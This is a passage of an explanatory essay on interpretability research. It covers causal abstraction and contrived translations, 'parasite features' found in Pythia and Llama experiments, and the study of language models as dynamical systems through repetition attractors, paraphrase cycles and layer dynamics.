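Sutter, Minder and colleagues then showed that ordinary training can find such translations. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The test sentences were ones such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested starts by working out the order in which the names appear. With complicated translations, it matched even models with random connections perfectly on held-out sentences. It also matched, though less well, the two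 smallest trained models, which hadn't learned to do the task. With linear translations, it matched the largest model almost perfectly only at the end of training, and the quality of the match roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

The complicated translations failed on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in training. This suggests that a translation should be trusted only if it works on new kinds of input.

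Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. Even a contrived translation lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. They compare the result with Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators and its successors, which also don't restrict how one reads off the internal structure. But they agree that a contrived translation explains little. If a child judges pairs of faces by the natural algorithm, we expect the child to be able to judge pairs of arrows too, whereas a translation built around the faces already seen gives us no basis for predicting how the child will judge arrows.

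This seems the right answer, though it makes much of the explanation depend on the choice of translation rather than on the definition. Researchers have suggested several restrictions besides linearity and generalisation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends matching each variable to its own separate part of the system, penalising translations that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. These checks reduce the problem but do not remove it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives another reason to use separate parts. Even if the algorithm and the network agree exactly under every intervention, that does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

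### When a subject's gender makes the verb plural

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that restricting translations to linear ones does not solve the problem either. They looked for a feature that no competent model of English should have. In their invented grammar, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs, so "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are".

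A small example shows how a linear translation can create such a feature. Suppose a model contains two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and does not affect the verb. The second, n, makes the verb plural when it is above zero. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1. The researcher rewrites these numbers as a = g and b = n − g, then copies a from a sentence with a feminine subject into one with a masculine subject.

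| | g | n | a = g | b = n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| The man, with a copied from the woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

Changing *a* to 1 while keeping *b* at 0 requires raising *n* to 1, which makes the verb plural. The translation creates this link between *a* and the verb, making *a* appear to be a feature that sets the verb according to the subject's gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output.

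The translation they found in a Pythia model with a billion parameters first rotated the axes of h and then applied a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. This is only slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use. Rotations alone had some effect, but it was much less consistent. The team then moved the model's state to points all over the plane of those two coordinates and recorded the output. Masculine and feminine subjects lay apart along one diagonal of the plane, while the output switched between singular and plural along the other. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on real agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, and found that each kind of sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

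Researchers had proposed the team's other case as an explanation of language models, whereas nobody would propose the gender rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability suggested that models might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team found a feature that behaved like the carried one. Replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind often worked.

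The two directions were again separate. Removing the plane that contained them lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at an average of 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent. This suggests that the model barely needs the plane to add, but the small drop isn't conclusive because, as the team notes, other parts of a model sometimes compensate for what a researcher removes. The team could also use the same direction for distinguishing inputs to change answers by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying.

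Researchers had already disagreed about similar cases. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an intervention need not be misleading, because a real representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues' cases are harder to defend in this way, because they combine directions with unrelated functions.

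The researchers suspect that an autoencoder could merge two unrelated directions into one feature in the same way. That feature would respond to the right texts and change the output as expected from its label, so it would pass even the strongest usual test. To detect the merger, a researcher would have to remove the feature or check where the model's normal states lie, as the team did with addition.

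### A language model as a dynamical system

Geiger and his co-authors describe language models in terms of algorithms and variables. A dynamical explanation would describe how the model's state changes over time, and there are two ways to define time. One can treat each layer as a step, or each token. The second is closer to the fly in its hot chamber, because the model's output returns as its input. If x is the text so far and p(w|x) is the probability that the model gives to the token w, each step is

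x → xw, with w drawn from p(w|x)

In a conversation, another person's words enter the loop as well, and the two speakers are coupled.

Ari Holtzman and colleagues observed in 2019 that each time a language model repeats a phrase, the probability of another repetition rises. If this probability were always 3/4, the chance of ten more repetitions would be about 6 per cent. But if it is 3/4 after one occurrence, 8/9 after two, 15/16 after three and so on, the chance is about 55 per cent. About half of all such texts then repeat the phrase forever, so the loop has become an attractor. This dynamical explanation works whatever the phrase means, but it doesn't explain why repetition raises the probability. An internal feature that tracks how often a phrase has occurred might explain that.

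The 2025 study *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* found a subtler example. When researchers had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on, the models often ended up alternating between two versions. The cycle persisted when the researchers made the choice of words more random or switched between models, which is good evidence of an attractor. However, this evidence concerns the text and doesn't show what happens inside the model.

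In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Jesseba Fernando and Grigori Guitchounts tracked activity inside a language model from layer to layer, treating each layer as a step in time. They report that the activity follows a curved path and, in early layers, behaves somewhat as if drawn to an attractor. The comparison is loose, because an attractor describes where a system ends up when the same rule applies again and again, but each layer has its own connections and there are only a few dozen layers.

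Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, treated each token as a time step and borrowed their measures from research on brain waves. They recorded 128 units of GPT-2 medium while it wrote 256 tokens. Their index combines how long fluctuations in activity persist with how much the units' synchrony varies. In 15 trials per condition, the index was higher when the model answered questions that called for reasoning than when it repeated a word, chose words very randomly or had damaged upper layers. Some settings came from recordings of waking human brains, and they accept that these are rules of thumb with no special justification for language models.

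A more basic problem is that the researchers recorded units in blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 of the model's 24 but damaged blocks 20 to 23. Activity in a transformer runs from lower layers to higher ones, so the damage could affect the recorded units only by changing which words the model wrote. More random word choice could also affect them only in this way. Given the same text, the recorded layers would have been in the same states in all five conditions. The index may therefore measure differences between the texts, such as how repetitive they are, rather than differences in how the model processed them. The researchers could check this by running every text through the undamaged model and recomputing the index.

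Researchers could separate the model's own dynamics from those of the text by disturbing an internal state while keeping the words fixed. The model processes each token using stored activity from earlier ones, so the disturbance could persist without appearing in the text. Measuring whether it grew or faded would distinguish networks that pass through the same states for different reasons, as it did for the three one-variable networks in the previous section. Steering experiments already disturb internal states, but researchers usually judge the effects by what the model writes.
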